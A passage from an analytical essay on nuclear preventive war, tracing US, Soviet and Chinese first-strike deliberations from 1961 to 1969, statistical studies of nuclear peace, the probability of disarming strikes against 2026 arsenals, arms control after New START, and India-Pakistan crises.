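*New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) describes what happened to the proposal. President Kennedy received a summary on 19 September and asked his commanders whether a limited first strike was feasible. The next day General Thomas Power, who led the bomber force, advised him to strike first if nuclear war became inevitable and the United States had located the main Soviet nuclear targets. Kennedy did not comment on this advice but asked how quickly the Soviet Union could launch its missiles. The answer was 5 to 10 minutes if crews were on alert with fuelled missiles, and up to three hours if they were on routine standby with unfuelled missiles and cold equipment. In October the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Lyman Lemnitzer, defended the existing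 plan and did not take up Kaysen's alternative.

Khrushchev dropped his deadline for a Berlin settlement on 17 October, so Kennedy never had to decide whether to order the raid. No surviving document shows whether he rejected it, or why. Fred Kaplan, a journalist who interviewed Kaysen for *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), reports that Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen was outraged by the idea and told Kaysen he was crazy.

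Kaysen's plan was for the United States to attack only after losing a battle in Germany, when the alternative might have been a much larger nuclear attack, so he was not proposing a preventive war. His study is still relevant because even he, who favoured planning a disarming strike at a time when the odds were unusually good, thought a small failure could kill millions of Americans.

### China's first bomb, 1963 to 1964

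China had no nuclear weapons before October 1964, so an attack on its nuclear program carried no risk of Chinese nuclear retaliation. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to show that the Kennedy administration planned for such an attack in some detail.

Kennedy himself led the push to consider a preventive attack on China's nuclear program. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president would find a nuclear China intolerable and wanted to be ready to act. Another official remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether an unmarked aircraft could destroy the few Chinese facilities.

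The military was less eager. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed options ranging from propaganda and a naval blockade to air attacks and a tactical nuclear weapon. Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman and a bomber commander known for his aggressiveness, called open military force unrealistic. He warned that China might retaliate, that the fighting might spread, and that China might not keep to a test ban it signed under threat. He thought Soviet support could determine whether the result was a wider war or a quick Chinese retreat.

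American officials approached Moscow in May 1963, July 1963 and September 1964, without success. Khrushchev was trying to avoid an open break with China, a fellow communist state. He told the American envoy that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained, and that countries without them shouted the loudest.

Taiwan's government was willing to help the United States attack China's nuclear sites. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, came to Washington in September 1963 and suggested commando raids. Kennedy, who had approved the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, doubted that aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men so far inland without being shot down. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing, but it required so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack instead.

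In October 1963 Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, questioned the reason for attacking China. He argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. The United States could strike China, but China could not strike back at American territory, so Chinese leaders would probably stay cautious. He expected some Asian governments to become more accommodating toward China, but thought the United States could counter this by reassuring them.

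In April 1964 Johnson completed a second study, on ways to attack. He saw some benefits, especially if destroying the program kept India and Japan from building their own bombs. But the United States might not know where all the facilities were, and a successful attack would gain only four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground. China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. Much of the world would condemn the United States for an unprovoked attack.

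Johnson doubted the intelligence on China's nuclear program, and it was even less reliable than he knew. American analysts believed that China would make its first bomb from plutonium produced in a reactor at Baotou, and Johnson thought that a Taiwanese sabotage team might destroy the plant there. But Baotou had no plutonium reactor. China used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which a raid on Baotou alone would have left intact. Johnson described the Lanzhou plant as incomplete and perhaps impossible to complete, but it had been producing uranium good enough for a bomb since January 1964.

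On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided it was better to let China test a bomb than to attack without provocation, and he agreed. China exploded its first bomb a month later. The president was running for re-election as the peace candidate and wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. These concerns probably mattered at least as much to him as Robert Johnson's analysis.

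Nuclear retaliation played only a small part in this decision. Robert Johnson warned that China or the Soviet Union might mistake a large bombing raid for the start of a general war, and a war with the Soviet Union could have become nuclear. But his main objections were that an attack would achieve too little and that a nuclear China was tolerable. George Rathjens, an official at the American arms control agency, disagreed with him after the test. He argued that the United States would suffer far more than China from losing two or three of its largest cities. He saw the damage a few weapons could do as a reason to destroy the program before China could deliver any.

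### Soviet threats against China, 1969

By 1969, the Soviet Union had become China's enemy. The Natural Resources Defense Council estimates that China had about 50 nuclear warheads that year and the Soviet Union had more than 10,000. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010) reports that the Soviet Union had increased its forces near the border from 14 divisions in 1965 to between 27 and 34, with up to 290,000 men, and had sent nuclear missiles with a range of 500 miles. China had about 59 divisions there, but they were lightly armed and had few vehicles.

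On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island. Mao Zedong seems to have wanted to discourage Soviet pressure, but Soviet leaders saw the ambush as aggression and began to combine offers of talks with threats. They hinted several times at a nuclear strike on China's nuclear facilities. According to a declassified American record of one conversation, published by the National Security Archive, a Soviet intelligence officer asked how the United States would react to an attack on those sites.

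China dismissed the threats until 27 August, when the head of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments this question. Chinese leaders then became so alarmed that they agreed to negotiate, left Beijing in October for fear of a surprise attack, and put their nuclear forces on full alert. Gerson considers this a rare case in which nuclear threats forced a country to negotiate.

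Historians do not know whether the Soviet leadership ever intended to attack China. Soviet officials may have sounded out foreign governments only to bring China to talks, since word was likely to reach Beijing, or to learn how the United States would respond to an attack.

The best-known account of the Soviet debate comes from Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978. He wrote in *Breaking with Moscow* (1985) that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to remove the Chinese threat once and for all with very large nuclear bombs. Another senior officer, Nikolai Ogarkov, replied that a few bombs would not defeat such a large country and would leave the Soviet Union in an endless war like the American one in Vietnam. Shevchenko was repeating what colleagues had told him, so his account is weak evidence of what was said.

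Gerson found that China's leaders had little confidence in their own nuclear weapons and relied mainly on their huge population and their readiness for a long war. Some Chinese missiles and bombers could probably still have reached cities in the Soviet Far East. Without the Soviet records, nobody can say how much that danger influenced Soviet leaders.

### Which fears kept the peace

The table separates the reasons for restraint that officials or later witnesses put on record.

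| Case | Surviving nuclear weapons | Long conventional war | Moral objection | Doubt that an attack would work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1950 | Minor | Strong | Present | Strong |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1954 | Strong | Less clear | Present | Present |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1961 | Strong in Kaysen's study | War would already have begun | Reported later | Strong |
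| United States and China, 1964 | None from China | Present | Mostly fear of world opinion | Strong |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Unknown | Reported second-hand | No record | Reported second-hand |

Doubt that an attack would work appears in every row. It overlaps with fear of surviving weapons, because weapons survive when an attack fails, but it can also exist without that fear. Officials thought that an attack might destroy its targets and still not achieve its purpose, because the Soviet army could march west (1950) or China could rebuild (1964).

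Officials usually recorded several reasons for rejecting an attack, any one of which might have been enough. They also had some choice about which reasons to record. A general who thinks a plan immoral may find it easier to say that it will not work, and a politician may prefer to present a practical decision as a matter of principle. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) observes that neither theorists nor historians have fully explained American leaders' choices about nuclear weapons.

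Conventional obstacles do not always protect a weaker state from preventive attack. Nuclear-armed countries have launched such attacks on states without nuclear weapons, as the United States did against Iraq in 2003 and Israel did against Iran in 2025. The United States and Israel attacked Iran together in February 2026. Neither Iraq nor Iran could have overrun Western Europe or fought with an army the size of China's. No country is known to have started a war to destroy another country's existing nuclear arsenal. Premise 4 predicts this pattern, although countries with nuclear arsenals also tend to be formidable in other ways.

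### What the statistics add

In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), Robert Rauchhaus tried to separate the effect of nuclear weapons from these other advantages by comparing pairs of countries in each year from 1885 to 2000. He adjusted for other influences on war, such as distance, alliances and relative strength. War was far less likely when both countries had nuclear weapons than when neither did, and more likely when only one had them. Pairs in which both were nuclear-armed still had many smaller military disputes.

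Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-examined these results in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). They pointed out that the earlier estimate implied nuclear weapons made war between two nuclear-armed states about 2.7 million times less likely, an implausibly large effect for any single cause. Using methods better suited to very rare events, they found no statistically significant difference in the chance of war between two states that both had nuclear weapons and two that had none. Pairs with one nuclear power had more low-level conflict but were not significantly more likely to go to war.

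The estimate is huge because the data contain either one war between nuclear-armed states or none, depending on how researchers treat the Kargil conflict of 1999. If a group of pairs of states has no wars, the best-fitting estimate is that war between them is impossible. An ordinary statistical model will move toward that estimate however small the group is, so the size of its estimate is weak evidence of how much nuclear weapons reduce the risk of war.

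The finding of no significant difference also does not show that nuclear weapons have no effect. The United States and the Soviet Union were nuclear-armed rivals for about 42 years, from 1949 to 1991, and the Soviet Union and China for about 25, from 1964 until they repaired relations in 1989. Neither pair fought a full-scale war in those 67 years of rivalry. If such rivals would have fought once every 50 years on average without nuclear weapons, there would still have been a 26 per cent chance of no war in 67 years. If they would have fought once every 20 years, the chance falls to less than 4 per cent. The strength of the evidence for nuclear peace therefore depends on how often these rivals would have fought without nuclear weapons, which nobody can observe.

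The studies also test premise 4 only indirectly. They record whether a country had nuclear weapons, but not whether those weapons would have survived a first strike, so China in 1965 counts the same as China today. They include wars of every kind, and few of the country pairs involved a state that feared a rival was about to overtake it.

The documents are better evidence on premise 4 than the statistics are, though only for a few governments. In 1954 and 1961, American officials considered the loss of a few cities terrible, even if an attack would end or cripple the Soviet threat. This supports the view that a small surviving force can be enough for a rising state to deter an attack. The 1964 decision on China supports premise 4 less directly, because American leaders concluded that living with a nuclear China would do little harm.

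None of these governments expected to lose its own ability to retaliate. NSC 68 described the Soviet Union as a threat to civilization but argued that the United States could stay safe by rearming. Eisenhower could let the Soviet arsenal grow because the American one was growing too. The record does not show what he would have done if he had expected the Soviet Union to be able to disarm the United States within a few years.

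## How sure an attacker can be of destroying a rival's arsenal

In 1961 the Soviet Union had a few dozen bomber bases and a handful of missile sites, and Kaysen still could not promise that the raid he planned would destroy every weapon. The great powers now have much larger arsenals, and many of their weapons are mobile. Premises 1 and 2 (that enough weapons would survive a first strike, and that the declining state's leaders believe this) are safer the closer to perfect the strike would have to be.

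### The chance that nothing survives

Suppose an attacker has the same probability, k, of destroying each of a rival's n weapons. If the outcomes are independent, meaning that missing one weapon makes the attacker no more likely to miss another, the chance of destroying them all is k^n. With 100 weapons and a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, the attacker has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. If k is 99.9 per cent, that chance is 90 per cent.

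The break-even risks calculated earlier were 3 per cent for a declining state that expected to lose everything in dispute and 48 per cent for one that was certain of disaster. If a single surviving weapon meant retaliation, the attacker would need these values of k:

| Weapons to destroy | To keep the risk below 3% | To keep the risk below 48% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.937 |
| 100 | 0.9997 | 0.9935 |
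| 1,000 | 0.99997 | 0.99935 |

Against 100 weapons, the desperate state could afford to miss about one weapon in 150, and the other state about one in 3,300.

Counting an attack as a failure if even one weapon survives may be too strict. The break-even risks assume that retaliation would do the attacker ten times as much harm as everything in dispute is worth, and one missile might do less. If it took at least ten surviving weapons to do that much harm, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons would face a risk of slightly less than 3 per cent of suffering it. The attacker's task is therefore much easier if its leaders, unlike Eisenhower, would tolerate losing a few cities.

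Surviving weapons also need an order to fire and have to get past any missile defences, so the risk of retaliation is somewhat lower than the chance that a weapon survives. But the victim may launch some weapons before the attack arrives.

### Why weapons might fail together

The weak assumption in this arithmetic is that each weapon's survival is independent of the others'. A hundred missile trucks may use the same kind of radio and hide in the same kind of tunnel, so an enemy that learned to recognise either could find many of them at once. One successful attack on a command system could also leave many missiles intact but nobody able to order their launch.

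Suppose an attacker has a new system for tracking 100 mobile missiles. The system has a 90 per cent chance of working, in which case the attacker has a 99.99 per cent chance of destroying each missile. It has a 10 per cent chance of having a serious flaw, in which case each missile has an even chance of surviving. On average, the attacker would destroy about 95 of the 100 missiles. If each missile faced an independent 95 per cent chance of destruction, the attacker would have a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying them all. Because the same flaw would affect the attack on every missile, the chance of destroying them all is actually 89 per cent.

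The remaining 11 per cent risk comes almost entirely from the possible flaw, so adding warheads would barely reduce the risk. To bring it below 3 per cent, the attacker would have to be about 98 per cent sure that the system worked. The attacker could test parts of the system in peacetime, for example by following submarines, but it could not rehearse a whole first strike against an enemy that was trying to respond. In 1964, American analysts were wrong about where China was making the material for its first bomb, a much simpler question than whether a first strike would work.

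Submarines are hard to find, but each carries many weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that Britain has one missile submarine at sea at any given time, carrying about 40 warheads. An enemy that destroyed the other submarines in port would have to sink only that one, so n would be 1 rather than 40.

A mixed force guards against a discovery that exposes only one kind of weapon, but *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) warns that this protection may weaken, because very large numbers of sensors, combined with automated data analysis, could make both mobile missiles and submarines easier to find. Even then, an attacker would need a separate way of destroying each kind of weapon. If it had a 98 per cent chance of destroying all the silos, a 95 per cent chance of destroying all the submarines and a 90 per cent chance of destroying all the trucks, and these chances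 were independent, it would still have about a 16 per cent chance of leaving at least one weapon intact.

### Better aim and better tracking

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have done the most to challenge the belief that large arsenals are safe from attack. Their article *The End of MAD?* (2006) modelled a surprise American nuclear attack on Russian forces that were not on high alert, and found that it had a good chance of destroying every long-range Russian weapon. (MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, another name for mutual vulnerability.)

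In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press used mapping software and unclassified models of nuclear strikes to argue more broadly that better accuracy was making hardened silos easier to destroy, better sensors were making hidden weapons easier to find, and cuts since the Cold War had left fewer weapons to attack. They summarised this argument in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*.

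Their clearest evidence is that hardened silos have become much easier to destroy. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying one, because the submarine's navigation and the missile's guidance were not precise enough. Lieber and Press put the chance at about 90 per cent by 2017. They concluded that a plausible attack could destroy even a force of 200 silos.

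Raising a warhead's chance of destroying a silo from 9 to 90 per cent cuts the number needed for a 99 per cent chance of destroying it from 49 to two. If an attacker aimed two such warheads at each of 200 silos, two silos would survive on average, and the attacker would have a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. Three warheads per silo would raise that chance to 82 per cent, and four would raise it to 98 per cent. Using four per silo would take 800 warheads, most of the roughly 970 that the United States has on its submarines. These calculations again assume that each warhead succeeds or fails independently, although warheads on the same missile would all be lost if the missile failed.

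Submarines and mobile missiles are harder for an attacker to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press note that the United States has since acquired radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster ways of getting the data to commanders, but they acknowledge that finding mobile forces is still a major challenge.

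*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), by Austin Long and Brendan Green, pieces together the history of American intelligence programs from declassified documents and other sources. It concludes that the United States had been much better at tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles than most experts believed. The programs used networks of underwater microphones, microphone arrays towed by ships, and radio signals intercepted by the navy, the National Security Agency and satellites.

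Lieber and Press report that in some periods of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. This shows that submarines can be vulnerable, but not that the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union. To do that, the United States would have had to sink all the submarines at about the same time as it destroyed the silos, bombers and mobile missiles, and before the crews or their commanders could react.

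The evidence on mobile missiles is less direct. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, admired Long and Green's research but expected critics to object to how often they used words such as "likely", "suggestive" and "could have". Long and Green said that they were not making stronger claims. Much of the relevant intelligence is still secret, so outsiders may be underestimating American tracking or reading too much into the programs they know about.

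More recent evidence comes from Israel's campaign against Iran's mobile missile launchers and storage sites. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* suggests that the campaign should worry Chinese planners, because China still relies heavily on mobile launchers and its force may be much less survivable than policymakers expect. But Israel took days to hit its targets, and Iran kept firing missiles in the meantime. Even a campaign that destroys most launchers in a week, which can be a great success against conventional missiles, can be a catastrophe if the missiles are nuclear. China is also much larger than Iran, and an attacker could not count on flying freely over it.

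### American, Russian and Chinese forces in 2026

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the three largest nuclear powers had the following forces in January 2026. Stockpiled warheads are those available for use, and deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiled warheads | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | 1,796 | About 34 |
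| Launchers for intercontinental missiles | 400 | 324 | 475 |
| Missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Bombers with a nuclear role | 65 | 60 | 20 |

Some American and Russian submarines are in maintenance at any given time. China also has about 300 launchers for a shorter-range missile, and about a third of them have a nuclear role.

Russia would be the most difficult of America's rivals to disarm. Its missiles in silos and on submarines are ready to launch within minutes, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). An American attack would therefore have to succeed before Russia's leaders could confirm it and order a launch. Russia's official policy allows a nuclear response to reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way to its territory. Any silos that Russia had emptied before the American warheads arrived would be useless targets, however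 accurate the warheads were.

China's forces are more exposed. Nearly all its warheads appear to be in storage, away from their launchers, though a few may be on submarines at sea. Storage lowers the risk of an accidental launch, but an attack could disable many weapons at once by destroying the storage sites or cutting them off from the missiles. The figure of 34 deployed warheads is very uncertain.

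China has built about 320 silos for one type of solid-fuel missile, which it can launch quickly. The Pentagon thinks China has put missiles in more than 100 of the silos in its three new fields, but there is no public evidence that these missiles carry nuclear warheads. If the United States could not tell which silos were loaded, it would have to attack them all. Firing three warheads at each silo would use 960 of the roughly 1,370 warheads the United States has deployed on ballistic missiles. Even if each silo had only a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving, there would be about a 10 per cent chance that at least one of 100 loaded missiles survived. The United States would have few warheads left to deter Russia, and it would still have to find China's submarines and 132 mobile intercontinental missiles.

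China is also building a system to detect an attack early enough to launch its own missiles before the incoming warheads land. The Pentagon reports that Chinese satellites can spot an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of its launch and get a warning to a command centre within three or four minutes. If China kept more warheads on its missiles, this system would make a surprise attack on its silos much less likely to succeed.

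An attacker needs to know how many weapons its enemy has, and outside estimates have often been poor. In 1984 the American Defense Intelligence Agency thought China had between 150 and 360 warheads and might have more than 800 ten years later, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reaches the current estimate of 620 only by assuming that China has made many warheads, perhaps 160, for its new silos. If the true figure were 2 per cent higher, China would have about 12 uncounted warheads.

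The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It earlier projected about 1,500 by 2035, a figure it no longer repeats, and even that would be less than half of the present American stockpile. China can make a disarming strike much harder without matching the United States, but more warheads would help only if they were not all vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

### Arms control after New START

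New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total, deployed or not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. Russia offered to keep the main limits for another year if the United States did too. The United States refused, and an American official called the treaty a "bad deal".

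Russia has said it intends to stay within the limits for now. If it changed its mind, it could put hundreds of stored warheads on missiles and bombers it already has, increasing its deployed force by up to 60 per cent. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that arming the bombers would take hours or days, fully loading the submarines could take months, and changing the warheads on all the land-based missiles could take several years. The United States also has warheads in storage. Its land-based missiles carry one warhead each, but half of them can carry up to three.

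Adding warheads to existing missiles would help an attacker more than a defender, because each side would have more warheads to fire at the other's silos while the number of silos stayed the same. More launchers or submarines would make an arsenal harder to destroy, but they take longer to build. The end of the treaty has therefore removed the limit on the quickest way to expand a force, though expanding it this way does little to help it survive an attack.

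The treaty also required the two countries to exchange data about their forces. Russia stopped providing it after September 2022, and without a new agreement, outside estimates will become less reliable. A potential attacker would be less sure that it had found every weapon, which may help deterrence. But a government that knows less about its rival's forces may also overestimate how fast they are growing, and fear of a rival's growth is one cause of preventive war.

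The presidents of the United States, China and Russia discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They repeated that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were not yet grounds to speak of renewed dialogue on nuclear arms control (Lenta.ru, *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению*, 2026). In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball proposes that the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers.

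Lieber and Press doubt that further nuclear cuts would make anyone safer. A treaty that reduces only nuclear weapons leaves fewer targets for a disarming strike, while conventional missiles, submarine-hunting systems and missile defences continue to improve. This is a good objection to deep cuts in warheads alone, but a weaker one to a freeze, which would leave the number of targets as it is, or to cuts in the number of warheads on each missile.

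### How much doubt is enough

For most of its nuclear history, China has lacked a force that was almost certain to survive a first strike and retaliate. *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* examines why China accepted this vulnerability for several decades. A government that believed deterrence required near-certain retaliation would presumably have built more weapons, or built them sooner.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, the Chinese political scientist Wu Riqiang (2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test whether Chinese forces could have retaliated after a Soviet first strike in 1984 or an American one in 2000 or 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in these cases. He concluded that China had set itself a very low standard for effective deterrence.

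Wu calls the principle behind this policy first-strike uncertainty. China tries to keep an enemy from being confident that it could destroy every Chinese weapon, without guaranteeing that any particular number would survive. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, he adds that the attacker's doubt must be large enough.

China's experience supports premise 2 better than premise 1. China was not attacked with nuclear weapons even when much of its force was vulnerable, as one would expect if doubt alone can deter. But the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 were much stronger than China and had little reason to fear that it would soon overtake them, so neither case shows how a desperate declining state would respond to the same odds.

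The wider disagreement is about how much risk leaders will accept. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, published by NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, describes as optimists those who think even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect. Lieber and Press take the opposite position in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), where they argue that an arsenal reliably deters nuclear attack only if no conceivable disarming strike could destroy it.

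Dallas Boyd points out that American leaders treat even one act of nuclear terrorism as intolerable, yet maintain forces designed for a first strike that might bring much worse retaliation. He adds that a first strike is usually judged only by whether it destroys an enemy's finished weapons, whereas counterterrorism officials worry about anyone who has the material to make one. By that stricter test, a disarming strike on China would have to deal with its stocks of about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of plutonium as well as its missiles. A government in ruins might never manage to turn this material into a bomb and deliver it, but an attacker could not rule out the possibility.

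### Why states kept seeking counterforce

The superpowers spent heavily on weapons for attacking each other's nuclear forces, which is hard to explain if they were sure that retaliation would follow any first strike. An analyst writing for the strategy website War on the Rocks asks why any rational strategy would include such attacks if they could not prevent unacceptable damage. One answer is that no government can ever be fully confident that an arsenal will survive.

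Several scholars see the same puzzle as evidence against the theory of the nuclear revolution. *Just Like Yesterday?* reviews four of their books, including Lieber and Press's *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* and Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020). Green used declassified records of the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations to study American policy in the later Cold War, when, according to the theory, the competition should have faded. He concluded that "the Cold War superpowers don't appear to have believed" the theory. American negotiators used arms-control talks to limit the Soviet advantage in numbers of weapons while protecting America's lead in quality.

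Green thinks they had good reasons to compete. New technology sometimes made weapons easier to destroy and sometimes harder, so a state that stopped competing might find that its forces were no longer safe. Competing successfully could also divert an enemy's resources and reassure allies, even without a nuclear war. A European ally might doubt that the United States would risk its own cities to defend it, and a powerful American first-strike force made the promise to do so somewhat easier to believe.

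Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, argues that a state with nuclear superiority can run a greater risk in a crisis than its opponent because it would suffer less in a nuclear war. In the earlier illustration, halving the harm from retaliation would double the break-even risk from 3 to 6 per cent, but a declining state would still need to be 94 per cent sure of escaping retaliation.

The historical evidence for Kroenig's view is disputed. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear weapons, and even nuclear superiority, help states deter others but do not help them force others to change their behaviour. *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority-Brinkmanship Theory*, a critique by the American air force officer McGinnis-Welsh, warns that seeking superiority could restart an arms race that the United States could not sustain.

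Defenders of the theory have usually blamed the competition on domestic politics or mistaken thinking. A Cato Institute (2013) paper similarly argues that American officials exaggerated enemy capabilities and the difficulty of deterrence to manage rivalries within the Pentagon, placate allies and, to some extent, bluff enemies. If so, the size of the counterforce budget is weak evidence of whether a disarming strike would work. Green and the other sceptics reject this explanation, and his archival evidence makes it hard to believe that Pentagon politics accounts for all of the competition.

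Other defenders, such as Jervis and Charles Glaser, made an argument that does not depend on the spending being a mistake. They thought the risk of unintended escalation would make even a conventional war too dangerous. On this view, neither side can win, even with a considerable advantage in weapons, because beyond a certain level of destruction it matters little which side has suffered less.

Both sides may be partly right, because limiting the damage from a war is much easier than making the war worth starting. A government that could cut its expected deaths from 100 million to 50 million would have a good reason to buy counterforce weapons in case war came, but no reason to start a war that might kill 50 million of its own people. Buying these weapons is therefore better evidence that governments doubted deterrence would always hold than that they thought they could disarm each other.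 Even the sceptics agree that nuclear weapons have made major war between great powers less likely, and neither Green nor Lieber and Press say that a disarming strike would be easy or appealing.

Lieber and Press are more worried about what happens after a war has begun. In peacetime, the dangers of a first strike are usually enough to protect even a small arsenal. During a war, an enemy that expects nuclear weapons to be used anyway may try to destroy as many of them as it can. Lieber and Press call the small Soviet force of the 1950s "a double-edged sword", because it made an American attack less likely but would have greatly increased the damage to the Soviet Union if war had broken out. They think the same was true of China's small arsenal, which may be one reason to expand it.

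## Limited attacks and crises between nuclear-armed states

If small arsenals are most at risk once a war has begun, as Lieber and Press think, it matters how easily nuclear powers can get into a war unintentionally. Under premise 3, any attack large enough to stop a rival's rise would carry a risk of nuclear retaliation, and under premise 5, leaders weigh this risk and act on it. Yet in the past three decades, several states have attacked nuclear powers without expecting nuclear retaliation, and so far none has occurred.

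### The stability-instability paradox

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that if two states both have a secure second strike, neither can sensibly start an all-out nuclear war, even in answer to a provocation. Each may therefore feel safer provoking the other in small ways. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox, because stability at the nuclear level may encourage fighting below it.

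Waltz came to the opposite conclusion. In a passage quoted in The National Interest, he argued that "large forces cannot be used against a nuclear power", because any increase in conventional fighting risks a nuclear strike. He and Snyder agreed that nobody would choose an all-out nuclear war, but disagreed about how well leaders can control the fighting below that level. Better control makes a limited attack safer for the attacker.

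Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald classify nuclear crises by whether either side has a strong reason to use nuclear weapons first and whether leaders can control escalation. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty 2026) applies this classification to South Asia.

| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders have little control |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reasons to use nuclear weapons first | Stability-instability | Brinkmanship |
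| Strong reasons to use nuclear weapons first | Staircase | Firestorm |

Small attacks are safest in a stability-instability crisis, where neither side has much reason to use nuclear weapons first and leaders can control escalation. In a staircase crisis, leaders might deliberately escalate step by step to nuclear use. A firestorm crisis is the most dangerous, because each side fears that the other will strike first and neither can slow events down. One reason to use nuclear weapons early is the fear of losing them, so improvements in counterforce, the ability to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons, could turn a crisis with weak incentives for first use into one with strong incentives.

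A declining state that tried to slow its rival with limited attacks would probably need several, since the rival could rebuild its factories. If each attack carried an independent 1 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation, three would carry a total risk of about 3 per cent, which was the break-even risk for a state that expected to lose everything in dispute. In practice the risks would not be independent, because a rival that tolerated one attack might be either less or more likely to retaliate against the next.

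### Kargil, 1999

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following winter, Pakistani soldiers posing as Kashmiri militants crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries. They occupied mountain posts near the town of Kargil that Indian troops had left for the winter, and from there they could shell the road that supplied Indian forces in Ladakh.

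India had never threatened a nuclear response to an incursion like this, and it had said it would not use nuclear weapons first. It responded with artillery, infantry assaults and air strikes. Prime Minister Vajpayee ordered the air force not to cross the Line of Control, and he maintained that order even after India lost two jets and a helicopter. More than 500 Indian soldiers died, as did at least several hundred Pakistanis. Pakistan withdrew in July, after India had retaken important heights and President Clinton had pressed Pakistan's prime minister to pull out.

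The nuclear warnings came from Pakistan, the country that had started the fighting. Its foreign secretary said in late May that Pakistan would not hesitate to use any weapon in its arsenal to defend its territory. Bruce Riedel, one of Clinton's advisers, later wrote that American intelligence had seen Pakistan preparing nuclear missiles for possible use. Pervez Musharraf, who commanded Pakistan's army at the time, denied that the country had any operational nuclear missiles.

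Kargil is the standard example of the stability-instability paradox, but Pakistan had also sent disguised fighters into Kashmir in 1965, when neither country had nuclear weapons. India's response differed more clearly between the two conflicts. Its army crossed the international border and advanced toward Lahore in 1965 but stayed on its own side of the Line of Control in 1999, though a wish for foreign support may partly explain that restraint.

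The political scientist Paul Kapur thinks the paradox misdescribes Pakistan's reasoning. Pakistan has the weaker army, so India could win a war that both sides were certain would stay conventional. In his view, Pakistan felt able to attack because the possibility of escalation discouraged a full Indian response and brought in outside mediators. A conventionally weaker state that was falling further behind might reason the same way.

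### India's strikes on Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist site near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India then suspended a treaty on sharing the Indus rivers, and Pakistan warned that it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war.

Pakistan does not rule out using nuclear weapons first. In 2002 Khalid Kidwai, the general in charge of its nuclear planning, told two Italian physicists that Pakistan might use them if India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its forces, strangled its economy or destabilised it politically.

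On 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorist groups. The political scientist Christopher Clary reconstructs the crisis in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). Two of the sites were in cities in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland, which many people had thought too sensitive for India to hit. India avoided military targets that day and called its attack "non-escalatory". Pakistan probably shot down several Indian aircraft within hours. Over the next two nights, it sent waves of drones, while India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars.

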